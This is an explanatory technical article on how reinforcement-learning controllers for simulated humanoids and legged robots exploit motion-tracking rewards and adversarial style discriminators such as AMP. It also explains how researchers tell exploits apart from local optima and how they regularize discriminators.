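# How control policies exploit learned style discriminators and motion-tracking rewards

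## How motion data become a reward, and what counts as exploiting it

Reinforcement learning is a common way to make simulated characters and legged robots walk, run and jump. A controller acts in a physics simulator, a formula assigns a numerical reward after every step, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward. Designers don't have to specify how a knee should bend, but they do have to write the reward, and "move naturally" is very hard to put into a formula. They therefore often reward the controller for moving like a person or an animal in recorded clips.

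A computer has to measure how closely a controller's motion resembles the reference clip, and every measure leaves something out. Some controllers have ended up lying on the ground and miming an acrobatic routine, and others have shuffled forward where the clip shows a somersault. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming when the unwanted behaviour satisfies the reward. Many odd movements in this field instead arise because training settles on a worse motion even though the right one would earn more reward, and this problem needs a different fix.

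### Rewarding speed alone

Motion data are meant to correct the unnatural movement that controllers can learn when they are rewarded only for getting somewhere. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) rewarded several simulated bodies mainly for forward velocity on courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. The bodies learned to jump and turn without specific instruction, but the humanoid often moved with what they call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Because a humanoid has many joints, many combinations of joint movements carry it forward at the same speed, and a reward for speed scores them all equally.

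A milder version of this occurs in legged robots. According to *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot rewarded for following a commanded velocity tends to take many small steps, because these keep its trunk speed nearly constant. Designers then have to add a separate reward for lifting the feet.

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated robot dog only for matching a commanded velocity. It learned to move by vibrating its feet against the ground. It followed commands very well, averaging 0.42 m/s when told to go at 0.4 and 1.61 m/s when told to go at 1.6. But its cost of transport (mechanical power divided by weight times speed) ran from about 14 at the lowest speed to about 5 at the highest. A policy also rewarded for resembling 4.5 seconds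 of motion capture from a German Shepherd had a cost of transport near 1 at every speed. The researchers judged the vibrating gait too violent to try on the real robot, and they attribute it partly to the simulator's inaccurate contact physics.

Designers can discourage such gaits with penalties. Escontrela and colleagues also tested an existing reward with thirteen hand-designed style terms, which reduced the cost of transport to roughly 1.4 or 1.5. But each term needs a weight, and designers often have to retune the weights for a new robot or task. Avoiding that work is a major reason to use motion data.

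### The body, the policy and the return

A simulated body is a set of rigid links connected at joints such as the hips, knees and shoulders. The software usually measures everything else relative to the pelvis, called the root. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained a 45 kg humanoid with 13 links. The humanoid's state at any moment is a list of 197 numbers, which give the links' positions, rotations and velocities, plus a clock value.

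The controller, called a policy, is a neural network that determines the action from the state and any goal, such as a direction to walk in. In DeepMimic it does this 30 times a second. The network outputs the centre of a probability distribution, and the software draws the action at random from around that centre. This randomness lets the policy try movements to which it still assigns a low probability.

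An action in these systems is usually a set of target joint angles. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint converts the target into a torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × joint velocity

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. The designer chooses the gains k_p and k_d. Under load the joint sags away from its target, as a spring would, so sending the angles of a recorded pose to the PD controllers does not reliably produce that pose. The policy has to learn which targets produce the motion under gravity and ground contact.

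Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid with γ = 0.99 at 50 decisions a second, so a reward two seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the same reward now. Because the return adds up over time, a motion with a modest reward at each step can still have a higher return than a better-looking one that ends in a fall. The usual training algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), compare the return that followed an action with the predicted return, make actions that did better than predicted more likely, and keep each adjustment small.

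The standard is a reference clip, a sequence of poses taken either from motion capture of a live performer or from an animator's keyframes. The clips in DeepMimic last between half a second and five seconds. Clips record where the body was but contain no forces. They also come from a different body, so someone has to adapt them to the simulated one, a step called retargeting. The resulting motion may violate physics. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) mapped public motion-capture data onto a simulated humanoid, and the resulting clips included limbs that passed through solid surfaces and bodies that floated.

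### Two ways of turning clips into reward

DeepMimic uses the more direct method. The clock value in the state, called the phase, runs from 0 at the start of a clip to 1 at the end. At each step the software looks up the frame for the current phase, measures how far the simulated body is from it in joint rotations, joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass, and converts these errors into a score. This tracking reward is dense, meaning that every step is scored, and its formula shows what is rewarded. Imitating reference motions was already an old idea in animation by 2018. DeepMimic combined it with deep reinforcement learning in a way that could reproduce flips, spins and kicks, and much later work started from its formula.

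Synchronization restricts the character to the clip's timing, and with a large collection of clips it also requires a way to select which one the character should follow at any moment.

The other way to turn motion data into a reward grew out of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It replaces the hand-written distance with a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour. The policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstration, and the two networks train in alternation. GAIL originally required the demonstrator's actions, which motion capture does not record. Merel and colleagues showed in 2017 that the discriminator can use features of the body's state instead, and they trained a humanoid with 56 actuated joint angles to walk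 and to get up from the floor. The quality of motions learned this way was still well below that of motions learned by tracking.

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) closed most of that gap. Its method, the adversarial motion prior, uses a discriminator to score transitions from one state to the next, and adds the resulting style reward to a task reward. It doesn't use a phase variable to synchronize the character with a clip. The largest dataset held 56 clips of eight people, totaling 434 seconds. A character trained on it walked at a target speed of about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran at about 4.5 m/s, although nobody specified when to change gait. Characters trained only on walking clips kept walking at every speed and missed the faster targets, so the range of gaits evidently came from the data.

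A tracking reward measures how closely a character matches a specific pose at each moment, while a style reward measures whether its movement could plausibly belong to the dataset. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) surveys both families and finds that tracking rewards are better at fine detail, while style rewards adapt better to new tasks but are less stable in training and give coarser guidance. *MimicKit* (Peng, 2025), a public code library that implements both, reports an average position error on a running clip of 1.3 cm with DeepMimic's tracking reward and 16.3 cm with AMP's style reward. The larger error need not mean worse running, because AMP doesn't keep the character in time with the clip, and a character can drift out of time while still moving in much the same way.

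The 2021 method is still in use. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) applies the original AMP style reward to 90 clips of people dodging, with a separate discriminator for each of four directions. *DAMP* (2026) uses the same kind of motion prior for humanoid walking.

### Exploit or local optimum

When a policy trained on either kind of reward produces an unintended motion, its return can be compared with that of the intended motion under the same reward. If the unintended motion's return is equal or higher, the motion is an exploit, and the reward is at fault. If its return is lower, but every small change to the policy would reduce it further, the policy is at a local optimum, and the fault lies in the search. The figures in this table are invented.

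| Invented case | Return of the intended motion | Return of the unintended motion | Return after small changes to the unintended motion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with rigid arms, under a reward that omits the arms | 80 | 80 | 76 to 80 | Exploit |
| A small hop in place of a backflip | 80 | 55 | 30 to 50 | Local optimum |

In the first row, longer training is useless. The algorithm already has everything the reward can pay, and where an exploit earns more than the intended motion, a stronger algorithm will only find it more reliably. The designer has to change what the reward measures or how it weighs its parts. (If the exploit depends on faulty physics, correcting the simulator will also do.)

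In the second row, the reward already ranks the two motions correctly. The policy keeps hopping because it would have to go through failed flips to learn the flip. DeepMimic points out that a character that cannot yet land a backflip gets a lower return for jumping than for staying put. Better exploration helps here. For example, some episodes can start in mid-air so that the policy reaches the rewarding part of the motion early, or training can follow a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that begins with easy ones. In a simple example of a curriculum from Heess and colleagues, a two-legged walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles gradually grew taller than on courses that mixed low and high hurdles from the start, with the same reward on both.

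Comparing the returns of the intended motion and the learned one is better evidence of whether the reward was exploitable than seeing which remedy works, because the remedies overlap somewhat. An extra reward term can also help a policy escape a local optimum, so its success does not prove that the original reward was exploitable. Better exploration may also happen to lead a policy to the intended motion when both motions earn the same return.

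Heess and colleagues used nearly the same reasoning in 2017. Their humanoid learned quite different gaits from one training run to the next. They suspected a local optimum when an odd gait also had lower final performance, and otherwise called it an alternative solution.

The vibrating robot dog looks like an exploit of its task reward. At all four speeds tested, its average speed was closer to the command than that of the policy with the motion prior, which was 0.03 to 0.09 m/s too slow. The comparison is slightly unfair because the second policy was also trained on a style reward, so it may not show the best that a natural gait could do. DeepMimic reports a similar result for a throwing task. When trained with only a task reward, the character ran to the target carrying the ball and hit the target in 93 per cent of trials. When it was also rewarded for imitating a baseball pitch, it threw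 the ball and hit the target in 75 per cent.

In DeepMimic, the full method reached 0.791 of the maximum return on a backflip clip. A policy that always began its episodes at the start of the clip learned only a small backward hop, but still reached 0.730. Both were scored under the same conditions, so the hop counts as a local optimum, though its return was only about 8 per cent lower than the flip's. With so small a margin, it would be reasonable to work on the reward as well as the exploration. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

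Authors seldom classify their failures this way. They usually write of "artifacts" or "local optima", often without giving the return of a motion they call a local optimum, so a reader has to infer the class from whatever numbers they print. Those numbers may not be comparable. Bora reports that after he removed the penalty on a humanoid's waist joint, the waist turned to its 45-degree stop and stayed there for every step. The logged reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy. This difference is weak evidence of an exploit because the correction put the waist back into the reward, so the two totals come from different formulas. The stronger evidence is that the first formula contained nothing to keep the waist centered.

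Comparing returns also assumes that the body can perform the intended motion. Bora wrote a reference clip by hand in which the robot lifts one leg, but the pose put its centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, where no robot could balance. He tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration, and none got the robot to stand on one leg. After he corrected the clip by leaning the supporting leg, playing it back through the joint controllers alone kept the lifted foot off the ground throughout. An infeasible clip is thus a third source of wrong motion, and neither of the usual remedies fixes it.

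Style rewards are harder to diagnose than tracking rewards. When AMP learned from a single front-flip clip, the character shuffled forward and never flipped, which Peng and colleagues describe as locally optimal behaviour. They report an average pose error of 0.425 m, against 0.278 m for tracking. The error shows that the motion was wrong, but not how much style reward the shuffle earned, or how much a proper flip would have earned from the same discriminator at the same point in training. It is plausible that the shuffle was locally optimal, since a shuffling character at least avoids a fall, but the pose error cannot confirm it.

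## How a style discriminator produces reward and how a policy can fool it

The style reward for a motion changes during training because AMP keeps retraining its discriminator on the policy's current motions. The shuffle that replaced the front flip may have scored well early in training and badly later.

### One round of training

AMP repeats five steps until training ends:

1. The policy controls the character for a batch of episodes, and the software records every state.
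2. For each pair of consecutive states, the software extracts a set of motion features, and the discriminator turns them into a single number, the score D.
3. A formula converts D into a style reward, and the software adds the task reward. Peng and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5 in all their tasks.
4. The new episodes go into a replay buffer, which also holds episodes from earlier rounds. The discriminator then trains on equal numbers of transitions from the reference clips and from the buffer.
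5. The policy trains with PPO on the rewards recorded in step 3.

The software records the rewards before it retrains the discriminator, so the policy always learns from a slightly outdated discriminator. A full run took 100 to 300 million simulated steps, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. In an image GAN, the generator learns from the discriminator's derivatives, which show how changing each pixel would affect the score. A motion policy gets no such information because its actions pass through a physics simulator before the discriminator scores the resulting motion. *ADP* (2026) trains humanoid walking with a related discriminator that, as in AMP, affects the policy only through the reward. The policy has to discover by trial which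 movements increase that reward.

### From score to reward

AMP trains the discriminator with a least-squares loss:

loss = average of (D − 1)² over clip transitions + average of (D + 1)² over policy transitions

The loss is lowest when D is 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's motion. The style reward is

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²]

| Score D | Calculation | Style reward |
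|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 − 0.25 × 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 − 0.25 × 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.25 × 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.25 × 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.25 × 4 | 0 |

The reward peaks at the target score for recorded motion and falls above it. The network doesn't limit D to the range from −1 to 1, so an unfamiliar transition can get a score of 2. The formula gives a score of 2 no more reward than a score of 0.

The ideal score follows from the loss. Suppose a certain transition makes up a share p of the clip samples and a share q of the policy samples. It contributes p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)² to the loss, which is smallest at D = (p − q)/(p + q). Putting this into the reward formula gives

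style reward = 1 − [q/(p + q)]²

With an ideal discriminator, a transition that never occurs in the clips receives a reward of 0, and one that is equally common in the clips and the policy's own motion receives 0.75. A perfect imitator therefore receives 0.75 per step rather than 1. Rewards close to 1 go to recorded movements that the policy still makes too rarely.

GAIL used a cross-entropy loss instead. In GAIL, D is the estimated probability that a transition comes from the data, and the reward is −log(1 − D). This reward is 0.69 at D = 0.5, 2.3 at D = 0.9 and 6.9 at D = 0.999, and it has no upper bound, so a policy can gain much more from the discriminator's errors. A perfect imitator would again be indistinguishable from the data, so D would be 0.5 and the imitator would receive 0.69 per step. A policy that found a trick scoring D = 0.999 on one step in ten, and received nothing on the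 other nine, would average the same 0.69. Under AMP's formula, a trick that received the maximum reward on one step in ten and nothing on the rest would average 0.1, against 0.75 for the perfect imitator.

Recent papers use both forms. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross obstacles, and *Humanoid Dodgeball* use the 2021 formula unchanged. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithmic reward. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) also uses it, but replaces 1 − D with a small constant ε whenever 1 − D drops below ε. This caps the reward at −log ε, or about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001.

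A policy can learn to end its episodes early when the style reward can go below zero. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a 1.8-metre humanoid trained to sprint with a discriminator whose raw scores could be negative. If every step earns −0.5, then 20 steps total −10 and 200 steps total −100, so a quick fall gives the higher return unless the task reward makes up the difference. This is an exploit by the test of comparing returns. Huang, Li and colleagues removed it by converting the raw score D to exp(tanh(αD)) − 1/e, where α is a constant, which keeps the reward between 0 and about 2.35.

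### Scores that are wrong in places

The ideal score assumes that the discriminator has trained on plenty of examples of every kind of motion. In practice it trains only on the clips and on the motion the policy has produced so far. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, point out that the discriminator learns to separate the clips from the policy's motion, not from everything else a body could do. Its scores for other movements are more or less arbitrary. Each policy update can produce new movements that the discriminator at first scores by extrapolation. If one of them scores high by accident, PPO makes that movement more likely.

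To test how reliable the scores are, Diwan and colleagues trained AMP on humanoid walking and then added growing disturbances to the recorded transitions. The average score fell as the disturbance grew, but at every level the scores varied so much relative to the average that a badly distorted transition could easily outscore a slightly distorted one. The distorted transitions did not come from a policy, so the experiment shows that some wrong transitions score highly, but not that a policy could or did produce them.

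Small datasets make such errors more likely. The single clips in AMP's imitation tests last 0.45 to 2.93 seconds, or roughly 13 to 88 steps at 30 decisions a second. The discriminator is similar in size to the policy network, which has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units with more than half a million weights between them. A network that large can memorize a short clip instead of learning what its frames have in common, which leaves its scores for other motions largely unconstrained.

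A discriminator that overfits to recent rollouts can start rewarding an old exploit again. Suppose the policy hopped on stiff legs in an early round and the discriminator learned to score the hop at −1. If the discriminator then trained only on the latest batch, which contains no hopping, its score for hopping could drift upward until the policy started hopping again. The replay buffer in step 4 is meant to prevent this by keeping old hops among the negative examples. Peng and colleagues say the buffer keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch.

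### When every motion gets the same low score

A discriminator can also be too good at telling the two sets apart. If it separates them perfectly, every transition from the policy gets a score of −1 and a style reward of 0. A clumsy step and a nearly correct one then get the same reward, so no action does better than predicted and PPO has nothing to reinforce. This is called saturation. If there is also a task reward, only that reward still guides the policy, and the gait could drift toward the kind that a reward for speed alone produces.

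Overfitting can also saturate the discriminator. A discriminator that has memorized the exact frames of a two-second clip can reject a good imitation because a foot lands two centimetres from the recorded spot. Li and colleagues expect saturation mainly early in training, when the policy's motion is still far from the data, and consider it especially harmful on rough terrain and in manipulation, where useful exploration is rare.

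Peng and colleagues said they chose the least-squares loss to avoid saturation. A cross-entropy discriminator passes its raw output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If two bad motions have raw outputs that differ by 0.1, and the discriminator gives each a probability of about 0.01 of being real, their logarithmic rewards differ by only about 0.001. Under the least-squares formula, scores of −1 and −0.9 give rewards of 0 and 0.0975. The two networks' raw outputs are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but AMP's formula is steepest near −1, where early policies usually score. *Hiking in the Wild* also justifies the formula by its smoother, non-saturating gradients. The formula does not help if all the scores are −1 or lower, because the reward is then always 0.

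Few studies have directly measured saturation in humanoid training. The most detailed measurements are by Diwan and colleagues, who trained AMP on 74 walking clips with a cross-entropy discriminator. They paused the policy's training after 0.5, 2 or 5 million steps and retrained the discriminator to distinguish the policy's motions from the clips. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations. Its scores for the policy's motions dropped to nearly zero, and so did its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the input.

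These results show how easily a discriminator can separate the two sets, but they probably overstate what happens in ordinary training, where the policy keeps changing and the discriminator gets a limited number of updates each round. The pauses also came early, within the first twelfth of the 60 million steps in a full walking run, and the test used the loss that AMP was designed to replace. In full runs AMP did learn to walk, with an average pose error of 0.51 m, the same as the alternative that Diwan and colleagues propose. They suggest that the constantly changing motion may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect, but they call the question open.

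Some recent humanoid projects have switched to a Wasserstein loss, which drops the fixed targets of 1 and −1. It trains the discriminator to score the data as far above the policy's motion as possible on average, while limiting how steeply the score can change. The score can then keep rising as the policy's motion approaches the data, even before the two overlap. Huang and colleagues adopted it for this reason. Their three main ablations change the network that processes the robot's recent history, the reward for turning and the number of discriminators, so they don't show how much the loss contributed.

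*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) compares the least-squares and Wasserstein losses. The policy trained with the least-squares loss picked up the general style of the clips but moved less naturally than the one trained with the Wasserstein loss. The researchers attribute the difference to less mode collapse (the tendency to imitate only a few of the clips) with the Wasserstein loss, so the result provides little evidence about saturation. They also had to bound the Wasserstein scores with a tanh function, because very large values could destabilize early training.

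### Irrelevant cues

A discriminator can separate the two sets perfectly without memorizing any motion if they differ in something unrelated to the behaviour. The clearest experiments on this are in robotic manipulation. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to imitate people who had operated them by remote control. The discriminator took camera images as input, and each task had 100 demonstrations.

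In the basic task, the arm had to lift a red block. A second version added a blue and a green block that had no role in the task. The table gives the best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs. The maximum possible score is 200. The baseline is GAIL, modified to end each episode once the arm seems to be succeeding, so that successful frames remain typical of the demonstrations. Image augmentation means random changes to brightness, cropping, rotation and the like.

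| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| The same, without image augmentation | about 115 | about 5 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |
| The same, without image augmentation | about 165 | about 10 |

The baseline failed because the discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It could therefore identify an episode as the robot's from any other arrangement, however well the arm moved. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers started training episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell the two apart, and the baseline did much better in tests with new positions. The discriminator also scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 demonstrations it had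 not trained on below 0.5, which means it misclassified the human operators' movements as the robot's.

The proposed method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of every episode, before the person or the robot has done anything. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart, it must be using something other than behaviour. Whenever its accuracy on them is 50 per cent or more, TRAIL reverses the loss for those frames so that the discriminator unlearns the cue. With this change, the scores for new demonstrations stayed close to those for the training set. TRAIL also needed image augmentation to cope with the extra blocks, as the last row of the table shows.

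Żołna and colleagues also tested complete saturation by fixing the reward at 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every frame the robot produced. The arm still learned to lift the single block about half as well as with TRAIL, but it scored below 5 with the extra blocks. It probably learned because the algorithm also trained the policy on stored demonstrations, which carried the reward of 1. AMP cannot train its policy on motion capture in this way because motion capture doesn't record actions.

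AMP's discriminator gets features of the body instead of images, so coloured blocks are not a concern. But motion clips can contain other cues, such as errors from retargeting. If the feet in a clip float a centimetre above the ground, no policy can reproduce that, however well it walks. Żołna and colleagues argue that such cues matter more as training goes on, because the discriminator has to rely on them more as the policy gets better at imitating the relevant features.

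The discriminator saturates when it relies on an irrelevant cue that the policy cannot control, such as the initial block positions or floating feet. If the policy can control the cue, it can exploit it. For instance, if all the clips happened to show people with bent elbows and the discriminator relied mostly on the elbows, a policy could raise its score by bending its elbows and shuffling along.

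### Retraining and the moving target

Retraining the discriminator removes many exploits. Once a policy starts using a high-scoring wrong motion, that motion fills the replay buffer, whose samples the discriminator is trained to score −1. If nothing like it occurs in the clips, its score drops and the reward disappears after some rounds. The bent elbows would also stop earning reward, since the discriminator would have to rely on another difference, perhaps in the legs. A hand-written tracking reward isn't retrained, so a flaw in its formula remains equally exploitable throughout training.

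The discriminator can correct a wrong motion only if the features it receives differ between that motion and the recorded one. If the features are the same, both motions get the same score no matter how long training lasts.

The drawback is that the reward keeps changing, even for correct motion. By the formula for the ideal score, a recorded movement that the policy rarely makes earns nearly 1, and its reward falls toward 0.75 as the policy adopts it. PPO's predictions are based on earlier rewards, so a good movement can earn less than predicted merely because the discriminator has changed since.

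Diwan and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze, in which a point has to reach a goal by the L-shaped route of the demonstrations. AMP's reward for each possible move from the same position changed during training, because the discriminator lowers its scores wherever the policy currently goes. The humanoid showed a similar instability. In one run with a stylized walk, its performance fluctuated and had visibly deteriorated at 16 million steps, though it eventually learned the walk. In another test, the researchers stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million steps but kept training the discriminator. The unchanged policy's rewards still varied widely between episodes, though less when the updates had stopped later.

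A reward that changes during training also makes it harder to tell exploits from local optima by comparing returns. A falling style reward may mean that the policy is getting worse or that the discriminator is getting better. To compare two motions fairly, researchers would have to score both with the same saved version of the discriminator. The training clips are a poor stand-in for the intended motion, since the discriminator may have memorized them. Clips kept out of training, like the 25 extra demonstrations in the block-lifting task, would show whether the discriminator recognizes the style.

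## Gradient penalties and other regularizers for the discriminator

AMP adds a gradient penalty to its discriminator's loss to limit how steeply the score can change near the recorded motion. The penalty is a regularizer, a term or setting that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too sharply. AMP's tests suggest that training goes badly without it. Later studies have moved or replaced the penalty, and they disagree about how much it matters.

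### How a slope drives the policy past the data

Suppose a clip shows a knee bending to 60 degrees, and the policy so far bends it to 50. The discriminator learns a score that rises with the angle, say from 0 at 50 degrees to 0.5 at 60. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 1 at 70 degrees. AMP's reward formula then gives 0.94 for the recorded bend and 1 for the exaggerated one, so the policy gets more reward for bending the knee further than the clip does. Once it does so, the discriminator lowers its score for large bends, and the score begins to fall with the angle.

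*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to two numbers. All the data lie at 0, the generator produces a single point x, and the discriminator's score is a straight line through 0 with slope s. The discriminator adjusts s so that x scores lower than the data, and the generator moves x toward higher scores. The slope is steepest when x reaches 0, so x overshoots and the discriminator has to reverse the slope. With infinitely small steps, x² + s² stays constant, so the point (x, s) circles the solution at (0, 0) forever.

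The table shows a simplified version with an invented step size. In each round, the discriminator lowers its slope s by half of x, and the generator then adds half of the new s to x. The last two columns show the results with a penalty of s²/2 added to the discriminator's loss, which also removes half of the old s in each round.

| Round | x, no penalty | s, no penalty | x, with penalty | s, with penalty |
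|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −1.03 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| 6 | −1.02 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.02 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

Without the penalty, x overshoots the data until it is as far away on the other side as it was at the start, then swings back. With the penalty, it overshoots slightly and settles near 0. A motion policy learns by trial and error, so its swings would be less regular, but the incentive to overshoot is the same.

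### AMP's penalty and its ablation

AMP's penalty is

penalty = (w/2) × average over clip transitions of ‖gradient of D‖²

with w = 10. The gradient lists how fast D changes with each motion feature, and ‖ ‖ denotes its length. The software adds the penalty to the least-squares loss.

The weight of 10 is fairly strict. A discriminator that scores every transition 0 has a least-squares loss of 2 and no penalty, so any discriminator whose penalty exceeds 2 has a higher total loss than this constant one. This limits the average squared gradient at the clips to 0.4, or a typical length of about 0.6. The scaling of the features determines what that length means in degrees or metres per second. The penalty applies only at the clips, so the score can still fall steeply between them and the policy's motion.

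The penalty also counters memorization. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier result that, for the original GAN loss, penalizing the gradient at the data is approximately the same as blurring the data with random noise. If the blur is wider than two centimetres, a discriminator can't reject a good step just because the foot landed two centimetres from the recorded spot.

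Peng and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on characters that each imitated a single motion clip. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, many skills took substantially longer to learn, and the final motions had visible artifacts. They call the penalty the most vital component, although the only other component they ablated was the discriminator's velocity features.

The size of the effect is hard to quantify because the ablation consists of learning curves and a video. The table of final pose errors covers only the complete method and motion tracking, so it has no figures for training without the penalty. The complete method was fairly steady across three runs, with errors of 0.030 ± 0.001 m for walking and 0.150 ± 0.028 m for a backflip. It is also unclear whether the artifacts were exploits of a steep discriminator or whether training had stopped partway through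 an oscillation. The penalty doesn't get a policy out of a local optimum, since it was active when the character learned to shuffle instead of doing a front flip.

### Where to apply the penalty

Some designs penalize the discriminator's gradient at the policy's own transitions, or at points interpolated between a recorded sample and one from the policy. The usual penalty for a Wasserstein loss applies at these interpolated points and pushes the gradient's norm toward 1, whereas AMP's penalty pushes it toward 0.

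In theory, a target of 0 is better than a target of 1. Mescheder and colleagues show that the two-number example converges with a zero-target penalty applied to either the data or the generated samples. It doesn't converge with the Wasserstein penalty, because a slope of 1 keeps pushing the generator after it has reached the data. They also prove that more general GANs converge with a zero-target penalty if training starts close enough to the solution.

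Generated samples are rarely that close to the real ones when training starts. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trained image generators on stacked handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations. With a gradient penalty only at the real images, training diverged early under both losses they tried. For one of the losses, they varied the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100, but training still diverged. Training was stable with penalties at both the real and the generated images. Their explanation is that early generated images are so far from the real ones that flattening the discriminator's score at the real images hardly affects the score elsewhere. Whenever training diverged, the gradient at the generated images exploded.

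This problem seems to apply less directly to AMP. AMP penalizes the discriminator's gradient only at the clips, but its policy never receives that gradient, so an exploding gradient can't produce an exploding update in the same way. It could still make the style reward jump between 0 and 1 for nearly identical movements, which would give PPO a very noisy signal.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tests the gradient penalty more directly. It trains a single humanoid policy for many tasks and uses a discriminator to keep the policy's behaviour close to motion capture. The researchers compared AMP's form of the penalty with the Wasserstein form at strengths of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 15, with five runs per setting. Without a penalty, training was unstable and performance was worse. A strength of 10 worked best for both forms, and the Wasserstein form did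 better than AMP's.

That ranking is the reverse of what the convergence theory suggests, possibly because the theory describes the end of training, when the generated samples almost match the data. A humanoid that imitates retargeted clips may never reach that point, and a penalty at points between the generated samples and the data acts on the region that the policy still has to cross. The discriminator in this experiment also received a code describing the intended behaviour, so the ranking may not hold for plain AMP. Both this experiment and AMP's ablation found that some penalty was necessary, and this experiment used more runs.

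### What other regularizers restrain

The replay buffer restrains the discriminator by changing its training examples. AMP's buffer holds 100,000 entries, presumably transitions, and each round of training collects 4,096 new ones. If new transitions replace the oldest, the buffer covers about 24 rounds, while a run of 100 million steps takes about 24,000 rounds. The buffer can therefore stop a policy from alternating between two exploits every few rounds, but it can't stop the policy from returning to an exploit it abandoned long ago. A larger buffer would help with that, but the discriminator would then train mostly on motions that the policy no longer produces.

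An information bottleneck limits how much detail the discriminator can use by making it judge a noisy, compressed code of the motion. Small differences between a clip and a good imitation therefore tend to disappear. Peng and colleagues say that this technique, from the 2019 paper *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, produced substantially more realistic motion than earlier adversarial methods. That system still needed a phase variable, so each policy could imitate only one motion. AMP's ablation doesn't compare the gradient penalty with a bottleneck.

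Designers can also average the scores of several discriminators that started from different random weights. A motion then earns a high reward only if most of them score it highly, which reduces the effect of any one network's accidental errors. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks share, such as those caused by a missing feature. A hinge loss suits this approach. It ignores a clip transition once its score is above 1 and a policy transition once its score is below −1, so training doesn't keep pushing the two sets further apart.

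A Wasserstein loss needs a limit on the discriminator's gradient. Otherwise the discriminator could improve its loss by multiplying all its scores by ten, without getting better at distinguishing reference motion from policy motion. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* uses a gradient penalty for this purpose, in addition to a tanh function that bounds the scores. Its comparison of Wasserstein and least-squares losses therefore tests the combination of loss and constraint rather than the loss alone. Gradient penalties are also used outside Wasserstein training. *DAMP*, for example, includes one to stabilize its motion prior for humanoid walking.

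### A large comparison of regularizers

The most thorough comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021), covers adversarial imitation in general. It is based on more than 500,000 agents trained on ten tasks. In five tasks, simulated bodies, including a humanoid, learned locomotion from another trained policy's demonstrations. In the other five, a five-fingered hand aligned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Two of these five tasks used human demonstrations.

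The researchers varied more than 50 design choices randomly and independently. This matters because a regularizer may look good only at a particular learning rate. They scored each agent by its average task return over all of training, so learning quickly also counted. For each regularizer, they report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a designer could expect after trying 13 random settings of the other choices.

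| Regularizer | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Rescales every layer so that the score can't change faster than the input | Best overall |
| Gradient penalty | Pushes the gradient toward a target at points between demonstrations and policy samples | Slightly behind spectral normalization |
| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units during training | Level with the gradient penalty |
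| Weight decay | Shrinks the network's weights | Level with the gradient penalty |
| Mixup | Trains only on blends of demonstrations and policy samples | Better than no regularizer |
| PUGAIL | Assumes that some policy samples are already good | Weak unless the discriminator learns very slowly |
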